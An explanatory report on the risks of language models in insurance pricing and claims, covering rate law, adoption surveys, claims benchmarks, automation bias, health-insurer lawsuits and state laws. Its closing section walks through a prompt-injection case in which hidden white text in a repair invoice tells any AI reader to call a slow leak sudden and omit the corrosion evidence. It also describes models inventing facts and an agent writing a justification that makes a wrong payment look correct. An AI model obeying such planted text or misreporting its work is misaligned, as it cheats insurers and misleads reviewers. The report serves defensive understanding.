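# Safety and fairness risks of language models in insurance underwriting and claims

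## How do insurers price policies and decide claims, and where do language models come in?

Insurance is a contract under which a company agrees to pay for certain losses in return for a regular payment, the premium. The insurer makes two main decisions about each customer. In underwriting, it decides whether to insure someone, on what terms and in which price class. In claim adjudication, it decides whether the policy covers a loss and how much to pay. Both decisions have always relied on documents such as application forms, medical records, inspection reports, repair invoices and photographs. Traditionally, underwriters and claims adjusters read these documents and used what they learned in a formula or a judgment.

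Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write text and often images, can now do much of that reading. Insurers are also starting to test models that recommend a decision or carry one out. A model may misread a file, and staff may miss the error. A claimant may hide instructions to the model in an invoice. Prices or payments may differ by race because of another variable linked to race, and a denial letter may give a reason that had nothing to do with the denial. Most of the law on these problems, and much of the evidence, developed around older statistical pricing formulas.

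### Sorting risks and setting a price

An insurer cannot know in advance what any one customer will cost. The Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for actuaries who price car, home and business insurance, defines a rate as "an estimate of the expected value of future costs" in its *Statement of Principles* (2021). When a customer's own record is too thin to support an estimate, the principles allow the actuary to use the combined experience of similar risks. An ordinary household's record is nearly always too thin. A driver with no accidents in five years may be careful or lucky, and five years of data are not enough to tell which.

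The underwriter gathers facts about applicants, declines some, accepts others with a higher deductible or an exclusion, and sorts the rest into classes. The insurer then sets the price using rating factors, which are characteristics such as driving record, location or the age of a roof.

In an invented example, 5 in 100 insured homes have a claim each year and the average claim costs $8,000, so the expected loss per home is 0.05 × $8,000 = $400. Fixed expenses add $50, and commissions, taxes and profit take 25% of the premium, so the base premium is $450 ÷ 0.75 = $600. The insurer then multiplies the base premium by factors for the home's features. If homes with a roof over twenty years old cost 1.20 times the average, and homes with a leak sensor cost 0.95 times the average, a home with both pays $600 × 1.20 × 0.95 = $684. A home with a leak sensor and a newer roof pays $600 × 0.95 = $570.

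Actuaries usually estimate those multipliers with a generalised linear model (GLM), a form of regression. In the common version for claim counts, the logarithm of the expected number of claims is a sum, b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 and so on, where each x is a rating factor and each b is a weight fitted to past claims. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of that sum gives the expected number of claims, and since adding exponents is the same as multiplying, each term becomes a multiplier on the price. An actuary can print the whole model as a table that a regulator can read.

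### What the law asks of a price

US states test prices against a three-part standard. In the words of the North Carolina General Assembly's *Rate standards*, "rates shall not be excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory." Under the Texas Insurance Code's *Excessive, Inadequate, and Unfairly Discriminatory Rates* section, a rate is excessive if it is likely to produce a long-term profit that is unreasonably high for the coverage. It is inadequate if it cannot sustain projected losses and expenses and its continued use would endanger the insurer's solvency or substantially lessen competition. Unfairly discriminatory rates include those not based on sound actuarial principles.

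The third term can mislead people from other fields. Insurers routinely distinguish between customers, and in this branch of law "discrimination" on its own is close to neutral. It becomes unfair when an insurer charges different prices to people with similar expected costs, or uses a trait the law forbids. The North Carolina statute allows different premiums for different loss exposures so long as they reflect the differences "with reasonable accuracy". That test addresses whether a factor predicts cost much more than why it does. The reason is central to the argument over proxy discrimination, which means treating people differently through a permitted variable that predicts cost partly because it stands in for a protected trait.

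Actuaries have disagreed over how closely to tie the legal standard for rates to estimated costs. The Casualty Actuarial Society rescinded its statement on ratemaking in December 2020, then restored it in May 2021 for reference in US-regulated pricing, after pressure from actuaries who work for regulators and consumer groups (Insurance Journal, 2021). Under the restored text, a rate meets the whole legal standard if it is an actuarially sound estimate of the expected future costs of the individual risk. The costs considered can extend beyond past claims. The Arizona Legislature's *Making of rates* provision includes past and prospective losses inside and outside the state, catastrophe hazards, and a reasonable profit margin.

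States do most of this regulating. The Supreme Court held in the 1860s that insurance was not interstate commerce, then reversed itself in 1944. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which left regulation and taxation of insurance to the states. State regulators then wrote the model laws that put the three-part rate standard into the framework still in use, according to the *McCarran-Ferguson Act* page of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). State regulators draft common rules through the NAIC, which is not itself a regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) explains that a model law has no force until a state enacts it, which can be slow and uncertain, and that there is no federal insurance regulator comparable to those for banks or securities.

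Health insurance is a partial exception because Medicare, Medicaid, the federal law on employee benefits and the Affordable Care Act all govern parts of it. The Affordable Care Act, for example, bars insurers from pricing individual and small-group plans by the customer's health. Congress could also take back more of insurance regulation by passing a law that expressly applies to insurance. An executive order on AI from President Trump raised the prospect of federal preemption, and JD Supra reported that the NAIC expressed "deep concern" and continued its work on AI rules.

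### A claim from first notice to payment

A claim starts with the first notice of loss, which may be a phone call, a web form or an email with photographs. The insurer opens a file and assigns an adjuster, who checks that the policy was in force and that it covers the cause of the damage. A typical home policy covers damage from a pipe that burst overnight but excludes damage from a leak that rotted the floor over two years, though photographs of the two may look much the same. The adjuster collects evidence (invoices, medical records, statements, perhaps an inspection) and sets a reserve, which is the insurer's running estimate of the claim's final cost. The adjuster then values the loss, subtracts the deductible and applies the policy limit. For a $9,000 repair with a $1,000 deductible, the insurer pays $8,000. If the insurer denies the claim, it explains why in writing.

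In health insurance, the doctor or hospital normally submits the claim. For many treatments, the insurer decides whether it will pay before the patient is treated, a process called prior authorization. A wrong denial at that stage can deprive the patient of the treatment as well as the payment.

Claims are governed by the insurance contract and state laws on unfair claims practices, not by the rate standard. Those laws forbid, for example, refusing payment without a reasonable investigation. Claim decisions depend on someone's reading of a file rather than a table of multipliers, so language models suit claims work better than pricing.

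### A formula and a reader

The pricing formula above always returns $684 for the same house. The more complex machine-learning models that some insurers use for pricing, such as boosted trees, also return the same price for the same inputs once they are trained. This repeatability does not make a price right or fair, but it lets an examiner test the price by changing one input, holding the others constant and seeing how the result changes.

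A generative language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, usually by drawing from a range of likely continuations, so two runs on the same file can produce different results. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) raises the better-known problem of hallucination, fluent text that contains facts absent from the source. The input is also free text, so two claimants can describe the same accident in quite different words, and no actuary has fitted a weight to either wording.

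Encoders are language models that turn a passage into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of generating text. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. An insurer can reproduce an embedding exactly if the text and computing conditions are identical. But Blier-Wong cautions that a reproducible embedding can still misrepresent the text, that it contains no explicit statement anyone could check, and that rewording the passage or changing the hardware can shift the numbers.

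His paper reviews foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, as a source of inputs to ordinary actuarial formulas. In one study he did with Kusmenko, a language model embedded written descriptions of policyholder variables, and a GLM then predicted claim counts from the embeddings. This GLM beat the conventional one, most clearly where there was little training data. In an earlier study, adding embeddings of street-view photographs to pricing models improved their predictions of the frequency of sewer-backup and water-damage claims. However, comparisons on insurance data have found no consistent advantage for foundation models built for tabular data over boosted trees. These studies test prediction and do not show that insurers price this way now. They still bear on the legal standard, because a single coordinate of an embedding may have no meaning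 that a regulator can name and argue about, as they can with a rating factor such as a roof's age. A photograph of a street also records a good deal about who lives there.

### Where the language model sits

Insurers can use language models at several points in pricing and claims, and what matters most for the customer is how directly the model's output affects the price or payment. The draft *Use Case Catalog* (2026), a set of reference designs for studying risks in insurers' prompts, spells out the steps involved. Its designs are illustrations and don't show how many insurers have built them.

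Of these uses, answering staff questions is the furthest removed from the customer. The catalogue's underwriting assistant turns an underwriter's question into a search, pulls passages from the insurer's internal guidelines and has the model write an answer with citations. An adjuster could search the policy wording for an exclusion in the same way, or look for earlier claims with similar causes. The answer may be wrong, but the person asked a specific question and can open the cited passage to check it.

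Summaries affect claim decisions more directly. An adjuster who reads a two-page summary instead of a four-hundred-page file does not know what the summary left out, and so has no reason to look for it.

Extraction looks humbler than summarising, a matter of filling in boxes, and yet it can reach the customer more directly, because the boxes often feed another program and no person has to look at them. The catalogue's claim-intake design has five fixed steps:

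- the model pulls the date, place, damage and signs of injury out of the first notice;
- it assigns the line of business;
- it scores severity from 1 to 5;
- it compares the facts with the policy's coverage rules;
- it writes a summary and proposes which team should handle the claim.

Each step uses the output of earlier steps, so a mistake in the first carries through to the last, where a staff member reviews the finished record. In the roof example, if a model misreads an inspection report and puts the roof at over twenty years old, the formula will charge $684 instead of $570. The formula always gives the same price for the same inputs, but the model may not read the same report the same way each time. Blier-Wong gives a subtler case from injury claims. A claimant's description of pain, a doctor's diagnosis and an adjuster's own assessment are separate facts, and a model that labels all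 three "confirmed diagnosis" loses a distinction the loss estimate needs.

When a model makes a recommendation, it proposes an outcome, such as approval, denial, referral or a specific payment. A person still signs off, but how much that sign-off adds depends on whether the person reads the file or only the proposal, and on how often reviewers catch the proposal's errors.

An agent is a language model that can take several steps on its own and use tools such as databases or payment systems, so it can pay a claim without a person's signature. The catalogue describes one for simple, frequent claims such as replacing a car's windscreen. It can look up the policy and the claimant's history, request a repair estimate from a vendor, set the reserve, notify the claimant and issue the payment. Its instructions include rules for when to pass a claim to a human adjuster. It also writes the justification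 for the file, so if something in the claim documents misleads it, it can pay a claim wrongly and leave a record that makes the payment look correct.

This order is a rule of thumb. An extracted field that nobody checks can do more damage than a recommendation that a good adjuster challenges. Customer-service chatbots also don't fit the scale well, since they answer customers directly but mostly decide nothing. Still, if a chatbot wrongly tells a policyholder that the policy excludes a loss, the policyholder may never file the claim.

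### How many insurers use it

The most-quoted American figures come from surveys that state regulators ran through the NAIC, one for each line of business. The results are on the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

| Line | Report | Insurers responding | Use AI, plan to, or plan to explore it | Are GLMs counted as AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | December 2022 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% | No |
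| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes |

These percentages count insurers that only planned to explore AI along with those that had used it for years, so they are not adoption rates, though people often cite them that way. The lines are also hard to compare because their definitions differ, as the last column shows (Humphreys (2025), *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). Health reached 92% under a definition that includes the GLM, a tool actuaries have used for decades, while auto reached 88% without it. Life came last even with the wider definition. None of the four figures separates language models from other AI.

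Auto and home insurers reported machine learning for risk scoring and for setting the multipliers on rating factors, and image analysis for accident photographs. Life insurers reported AI for approval and denial decisions and for assigning underwriting classes. In health, Humphreys reports that 62% of companies had models in production for claim adjudication and 29% for prior authorization, while none had AI in production to calculate rating factors. Among insurers selling individual health plans, 52 reported AI for approving prior authorizations and 9 for denying them (the survey's counts often include planned as well as live systems). This gap is only partly reassuring, because if software approves the easy requests, the rest reach human reviewers already marked as doubtful. Some health insurers also mentioned extracting information from scanned clinical documents and checking medical records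 against clinical criteria. Language models are well suited to this work, although the memo does not specify what kind of model was used.

Surveys from 2026 suggest that insurers are using AI more widely, but they don't establish how widely. AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, found that 41% of the insurers and managing general agents (firms that underwrite on an insurer's behalf) it surveyed were actively using AI across core business areas, and nearly 20% considered themselves at an advanced stage. Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* (2026) reports that, in the same survey of 152 firms, live use was highest in IT and software development (38%) and administration (27%), while claims, underwriting and actuarial departments were at various stages of exploring and piloting AI. Recamara's *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (2026) reports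 that by October the rating agency Moody's had found that two-thirds of North American insurers and brokers had AI in production across core operations. Moody's included brokers and asked a different question, so the difference between 41% and two-thirds doesn't measure growth over the six months between the surveys. Both surveys cover all kinds of AI, not only language models.

The best count for language models in particular comes from Europe. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries only about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, including chatbots. Nearly two-thirds were using it, though most had not got past proof of concept. Of the uses they reported, 64% were internal, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports or helping underwriters, and 36% were customer-facing. The insurers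 named hallucination as the leading risk. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) counts only 84 agents among 957 reported uses, mostly at an early stage and more of them meant for customer service than for the back office. Insurers expected agents to spread into claims, underwriting and fraud detection within three to five years. In the United States, the head of ACORD, the industry's data-standards body, said in *Insurance AI's Next Test* (Blosfield, 2026) that insurers were beginning to look to agents as their next phase.

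## How often do language models misread insurance files, and does human review catch it?

Insurers rarely publish how often their language models misread real files, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, sets of test cases with known answers. On the newest benchmark for claims, six models correctly decided whether to pay or deny in 74% to 80% of cases. Insurers usually reply that a person signs off on the result, but in medical experiments, reviewers who saw a wrong suggestion often adopted it. Lawsuits against three US health insurers depend on whether the people behind the denials had really judged each case.

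### What the errors look like

Sometimes a model invents a fact. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, describe a model that credited a property with a monitored alarm system that was not in the application. Inventions of this kind tend to be plausible. Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, had 13 models help an underwriter at a simulated business insurer with 300 tasks. When asked to suggest further products for an applicant, two smaller OpenAI models named products 58% to 66% of the time that the insurer did not sell. The models had relied on general knowledge of insurance instead of checking the insurer's guidelines. All the products were common elsewhere in the industry, and a busy reviewer has little reason to question a familiar product name.

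A model can also miss an exclusion, or miss the exception that restores the cover. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested this with a construction policy modelled on London market wording. The policy never pays to fix a defective part, but it does pay for other property that the failed part damages. It pays for sound work that builders tear out just to reach the defect only if the project is worth at least £100 million, or at least £500 million if the defect was in the design. So if builders tear out a good wall to reach a badly designed beam, the policy pays for the wall on a £500 million project but not on a £200 million one.

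In March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 56 of 58 such questions correctly. In April it answered all 74 in an enlarged set, as did two Anthropic models. On 20 harder questions, three of four model set-ups made the same mistake of accepting a claim that the policy did not cover. Simpson and his co-authors work for Aethis, which sells a competing rule engine. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the construction questions, and no insurance professional checked them. Strong models can evidently handle most of these clauses. The more useful finding is that a model's performance can change over time. The firmest evidence comes from another part of the study, on an invented spacecraft-certification law. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven of those questions, then failed all seven again in each of ten reruns. A month later, under the same model name and with no announced update, it missed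 only one question in the whole set, so an insurer that had validated the model in March would have been using a model that behaved differently in April.

Misapplied terms are harder to spot because the model quotes real text. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested whether models could identify which life-insurance contracts in a group covered a given scenario. One scenario concerned a policy on two joint lives, and only one contract in the group was of that type. Gemini and ChatGPT often cited phrases such as "whole life insurance" from contracts to which the scenario did not apply. They found the phrases but used a different test from the benchmark's to decide whether they were relevant.

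Language models can also give different answers when the same prompt is run again, though the evidence for this comes from neighbouring fields. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same prompt five times in a day, asking whether a blood-glucose meter study met a minimum number of meters and measurements. Two runs reached opposite answers, citing different studies in the same document, and the other three answered that they could not determine it. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a similar test on court judgments, with the model's randomness setting at zero. Two identical runs each found roughly 80 legal issues, of which they shared 63. The model agreed with a human expert about as well, so some of the variation may be ordinary disagreement on a task that requires this much judgment. Even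 so, two claimants with identical files could get different results.

Running a model several times and comparing the answers exposes random errors but misses those it repeats every time, like the 70 failed attempts above. Dsouza and her colleagues ran their underwriting tasks up to four times and found that correctness fell by roughly 20% when they counted only tasks the model got right repeatedly. If a model that is right 90% of the time made its errors at random, it would get a task right four times in a row only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The smaller drop in the study suggests that models fail some tasks on every run.

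### A second pass by a critic

Roy and Singh tried to catch errors before a person sees them. Their system reads a business's application and supporting documents, finds the relevant parts of the insurer's underwriting manual, and drafts a recommendation to issue the policy, decline it or refer it. A second copy of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then acts as a sceptical internal reviewer. It is told to check every stated fact against the application, list unsupported assumptions and broken guidelines, and test the draft against a hypothetical scenario. The first copy revises its draft once, and a human underwriter makes the decision.

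The test covered 500 cases, of which 100 were simple, 250 medium and 150 complex, and ran them with and without the critic. The critic reduced the share of cases with at least one made-up detail from 11.3% to 3.8%. Accuracy, measured as agreement with expert underwriters, rose from 92% to 96%. The system would have wrongly issued a policy 18 times without the critic and 5 times with it. Accuracy improved most on complex cases, from 85% to 93%, compared with 93% to 97% on medium cases and 98% to 99% on simple ones. In one example, a restaurant's application reported no liquor service, but the attached menu listed a full bar. Without the critic, the system recommended standard restaurant rates; the critic caught the contradiction. The second pass added five minutes and about 26 cents per case.

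The study's weakest part is its test set. The 500 cases come from a dataset by Snorkel AI, a company that produces training and test data. Snorkel AI's *Building the benchmark* (2025) describes the dataset as a simulation of one fictional insurer dealing with thousands of invented companies, in which the underwriter often has little more than a company's name, headcount and annual revenue. Experienced underwriters helped make the cases realistic, but real files are longer and messier, and Roy and Singh treat their figures as upper bounds on what a working system would achieve. They also tested only one model on one insurer's guidelines.

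The study also can't show whether an underwriter working alone errs more or less than the system, because the experts' decisions are the answer key and human underwriters therefore score 100% by definition. Some of the reported figures are inconsistent too. An error rate of 11.3% on 500 cases would be 56.5 cases, which isn't a whole number, and the human benchmark of 100% becomes 98% in the discussion of complex files. The critic's main limitation is that it shares the first model's blind spots. In one case, neither copy fully recognised that a daycare on the premises triggered a special rule.

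### Scores on underwriting and claims

*Design, Results and Industry Implications* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on CUFEInse, a broad insurance benchmark of 14,430 questions. The benchmark dates from November 2025 and comes from the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing. Overall scores ran from 71 to 90 out of 100, and Ant Group had trained the top model specifically on insurance data. Scores ran from 67 to 87 on the group of tasks that includes underwriting and claim decisions. General-purpose models did badly on tasks that combine insurance and medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 49 when judging disease risk from a physical examination report. One Qwen model scored about 60 on underwriting and claim decisions because it failed to connect an applicant's declared high blood pressure with the product's rule on that condition.

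Those models are now old, and the questions follow Chinese law and practice. Most of the models also scored below 40 on actuarial calculation. By July 2026, *INS-ActBench* (2026) had tested nine newer models and found them strong on standard actuarial calculations but still behind human experts on long case files and on work with spreadsheets and code. Between those two studies, Dsouza and colleagues tested 13 models on underwriting tasks. The models got 30% to 90% of the tasks right, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was nearly perfect when the correct answer matched general knowledge of insurance, but 66% accurate when the insurer's own rules made the answer surprising. A generic test would therefore overstate Haiku's accuracy at a company with unusual rules.

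The newest and most detailed test of language models on insurance claims is *InsClaimBench* (2026), by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities. Claims experts, helped by language models, broke policy terms and insurance law into small true-or-false rules, such as whether the claimant disclosed a condition truthfully. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote 3,780 car, property and health insurance claim files, each designed to make particular rules true or false. Fixed logic determined the correct decision and payment for each file. The average file involves about 23 rules.

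| Model | Right decision to pay or deny | Right decision and right amount | Every rule in the file right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.2% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.1% | 69.7% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.3% | 73.2% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.5% | 69.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 76.6% | 64.9% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.2% | 47.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.5% of individual rules correctly but got every rule right in only 37% of files. Most of the gap comes from errors accumulating across the rules in a file. A model that is right 95.5% of the time on each of 23 independent rules gets all of them right about 35% of the time. A supplier can therefore quote an accuracy in the mid-nineties for single judgments even if its model makes a mistake in most files.

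In 48% to 67% of files, depending on the model, the model got at least one rule wrong but still reached the right final decision. An insurer that checks only outcomes would miss these mistakes, and the same mistake may matter in the next file. GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong 44% of the time on one property rule, which asks whether an expense falls under an exclusion. All six models scored lowest, at 70% to 76%, on working out what had happened and what caused it, such as whether a pipe burst or leaked slowly. When the researchers changed one fact in a file so that a stage's answer should change too, the models got 29% to 40% of the new answers wrong, even where they had judged the original file correctly.

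Four claims experts reviewed about a tenth of the case families and got 97% of the decisions right. Their lead of 17 points or more over the models is probably inflated, because the experts had the rules and payment formulas in front of them, while the models worked from the claim file, without the list of rules, when deciding whether to pay. Several of the six models are also their makers' smaller, faster versions, and stronger ones may do better. However, the models may do worse on real files, which have missing pages and conflicting statements that the synthetic ones lack. The benchmark also scores wrong denials and wrong payments the same, although they affect the claimant very differently.

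### What reviewers do with a wrong suggestion

If a model is wrong in one claim out of five, or even one in twenty-five, a human reviewer has to catch the error. That reviewer may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

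The clearest numbers come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were simulated, so the study measured how doctors respond to advice they attribute to AI.

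The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation with 223 health professionals that supports the same conclusion. Correct AI advice raised the chance of a correct decision by a factor of ten, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what participants managed without help. According to the review, people also defer more when an answer is hard to check independently, as it is with a four-hundred-page claim file.

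Language models produce a similar pattern. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's list of possible diagnoses significantly helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. When the model's output was biased, most of the benefit disappeared. Doctors can also ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* discusses an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though the model did well by itself.

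There is evidence against a strong, general automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online pieceworkers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and the three that found a bias under the same conditions found a much weaker one. A claims adjuster is also an expert on a familiar task, which should reduce the bias. But the survey's explanation for the online workers' bias is that they are paid to go fast and have no reason to check, and an adjuster with a daily quota is in a similar position.

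Suppose a model gets 4% of 1,000 files wrong, as Roy and Singh's better system did. If reviewers responded to wrong suggestions as the radiologists did, very experienced reviewers would correct about 18 of the 40 errors, and inexperienced ones about 8. Nobody has measured this for claims, and the true correction rate could be better or worse. It might be worse because nearly a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong, whereas these reviewers would see an error only once in 25 files and have even less reason to stay alert.

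### Three lawsuits about who decided

The best-known disputes come from US health insurance, and none involves a language model. They are still the closest evidence on how review works inside a large insurer, because in each one the plaintiffs claim that software made the decisions and that human review was nominal.

The suit against UnitedHealth, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. It concerns the use of a tool called nH Predict, from a UnitedHealth subsidiary, in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal health programme for older people. nH Predict is a statistical model that compares a patient with a database of earlier patients and predicts how long they will need care, such as a stay in a nursing facility. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying around the predicted date even when the patient's doctors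 disagreed, and that it pressed employees to keep to the prediction. The company replied that the tool helps staff and families plan care but does not make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria.

The complaint alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, a figure widely repeated in news reports. This is the share of denials overturned after patients appealed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those patients probably have the strongest cases, so the 90% figure cannot measure how often the tool is wrong, but it does suggest that many wrong denials stand because nobody contests them. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, ruling that federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The insurer's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and doctors would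 make these decisions.

Humana faces a similar suit, *Barrows v. Humana*, in a Kentucky federal court over its use of nH Predict in its Medicare Advantage plans. Humana answered that it keeps a "human in the loop" and that only its physician medical directors make adverse coverage decisions. The court let part of the case proceed in 2025.

Cigna's software, PxDx, is simpler. It flags a bill if the procedure code is not on a list of approved procedures for the diagnosis code. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Members sued in California in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, alleging that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it speeds up payment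 for common, low-cost tests, and that it doesn't stop anyone getting care because it runs after treatment. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed, including the argument that a doctor's approval of the software's result does not meet a plan's promise that a medical director will decide what is medically necessary.

All three rulings came at an early stage, when a judge decides only whether the allegations would break the law if true. Two of the cases have survived so far largely because of what the insurers promised in writing about who would make decisions, so an insurer that promised less might have had a better chance of getting the case dismissed.

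### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

Several states have since turned that promise into a legal duty. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. That last condition is aimed at the kind of prediction nH Predict makes. The law's wording is broad enough to cover PxDx, whether or not it counts as AI.

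Other states followed in 2025 with different wording. Texas barred automated systems from making a denial of this kind "wholly or partly". Nebraska's weaker rule barred insurers from using AI as the sole basis for one. Arizona's law, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and to use independent medical judgment without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. In September 2026 Connecticut's comptroller, Sean Scanlon, announced AI rules for the health plans of state employees and asked legislators to pass similar ones for every health plan the state regulates (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

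These laws leave large gaps. State insurance law does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical costs directly, and federal rules largely displace it for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not decide the UnitedHealth or Humana cases. Medicare's 2024 guidance allows insurers to use software to predict a patient's length of stay, but does not let them end payment based on the prediction alone. The state laws also cover only medical necessity, so they don't help a homeowner whose water-damage claim a model has misread.

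A law can require a clinician to decide without saying what deciding involves. ProPublica reported that a licensed doctor signed every PxDx denial. If a statute requires only a licensed decision-maker, an insurer could argue that 1.2 seconds and a signature were enough. Arizona requires individual review and independent judgment, which makes that argument much harder, though a regulator would still need records showing what the doctor had looked at. The laws are also less clear about language models that summarise files for the doctor. Such a model doesn't deny claims itself, but a summary that leaves out a failed earlier treatment may determine the outcome.

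### What makes review more than a signature

In Roy and Singh's study, an underwriter needed about two hours to work through a case by hand and 5 to 10 minutes to review the system's recommendation. Almost all of the saving comes from the underwriter no longer reading the whole file, but reading it is also how they would notice what the model missed. Insurers therefore cannot keep the full saving and still have a fully independent check. They can choose where to spend reviewers' time, for instance by having them record their own view on denials and large claims before they see the model's, and letting routine approvals through faster.

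Reviewers can check a recommendation faster when each fact links to its source page, and Roy and Singh's system could trace its facts in 96% of cases. But links don't show reviewers what the model missed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. (A later section discusses whether a language model's stated reasons match what produced its decision.) *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studied people judging an AI that they knew to be mostly right, concluded that giving such judges useful help is difficult. A list of contradictions in the file, like the bar menu that the critic found, may be more useful than a fluent argument for one outcome because it gives the reviewer something specific to resolve.

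An insurer can also measure how carefully its reviewers check the model's work. Roy and Singh recommend regular audits that compare how often underwriters accept the system's recommendations with how often those recommendations are right. If a model is right 96% of the time and reviewers accept 99.9% of what it proposes, they are missing nearly all of its mistakes. Managers can also add files with known errors to the queue, count how many come back corrected, and log how long each file stays open. Such a log would produce figures like Cigna's 1.2-second average, which journalists made public.

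## Can a document sent in by a claimant give orders to the insurer's model?

It can, because a language model may act on text inside a document that the insurer only wanted it to read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The misreadings described so far are accidents, but with an injection, someone outside the company chooses the file, the mistake and who gains from it. Accuracy measured on files without injections is therefore a poor guide to the risk. The evidence comes mostly from outside insurance, from a 2025 test of chat services and a series of court cases in Brazil and the United States. No confirmed case from an insurance claim appears to have reached the news.

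### One stream of text

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written claims program passes a customer's surname to the database in a slot reserved for data, so a database command typed as a surname is simply stored as a surname. A language model has no such slot. The insurer's software joins its own instructions, an extract from the policy, the claimant's documents and the question into one long text, and the model bases its answer on all of it. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's client alert by Bush and Gray, describes a single stream of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) with no enforced boundary between trusted instructions and material for analysis.

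Developers can put labels around a document to separate it from the instructions, and model makers train their models to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in a file. But the labels are also just text in the model's input, and the priority is a tendency the model learned from examples, with nothing outside the model to enforce it.

Claims work makes the problem harder because honest documents often contain instructions. A contractor sends a second invoice and asks the reader to disregard the first, or a hospital puts a payment address on its bill. A good claims handler acts on some of these requests and ignores others, depending on who wrote them and whether that person has the authority to make them. A model has to make the same judgment from the context and from wording that an attacker may have written.

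### A repair invoice with a sentence nobody can see

In an invented claim, water from a pipe has ruined a kitchen floor, and the homeowner's policy covers a sudden burst but excludes a slow leak. The claimant uploads a repair shop's PDF invoice for $9,000, and the deductible is $1,000. The claim file also holds a report from the plumber who came first, who noted heavy corrosion and old stains on the joists. That points to a slow leak, so on a fair reading the insurer owes nothing. But the invoice also contains a sentence in white type on the white page, telling any AI system that reads the file to treat the damage as sudden and leave out signs of anything else.

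An adjuster who opens the PDF sees an ordinary invoice, but the model usually works from the characters stored in the file. Sagin, who heads a state bar's AI committee, explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, a guide for Brazilian lawyers, that most systems extract these characters with little regard to their colour, size or position. White text on a white page can therefore reach the model, as can tiny type and text beyond the edge of the page. Anyone can see the effect by copying a page into a plain text editor, where the white text appears in black. A system that reads an image of the page would miss the white text, but Sagin notes that modern systems seldom work that way when the PDF already contains text.

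The model receives the instruction as part of the claimant's document, between the price of the floorboards and the total. The model may ignore it. If the model obeys, the harm depends on what the insurer allows the system to do.

Even if the system only writes summaries, a sentence hidden in an invoice can change what the adjuster learns about the plumber's report. The summary might describe a burst pipe and leave out the corrosion the plumber reported.

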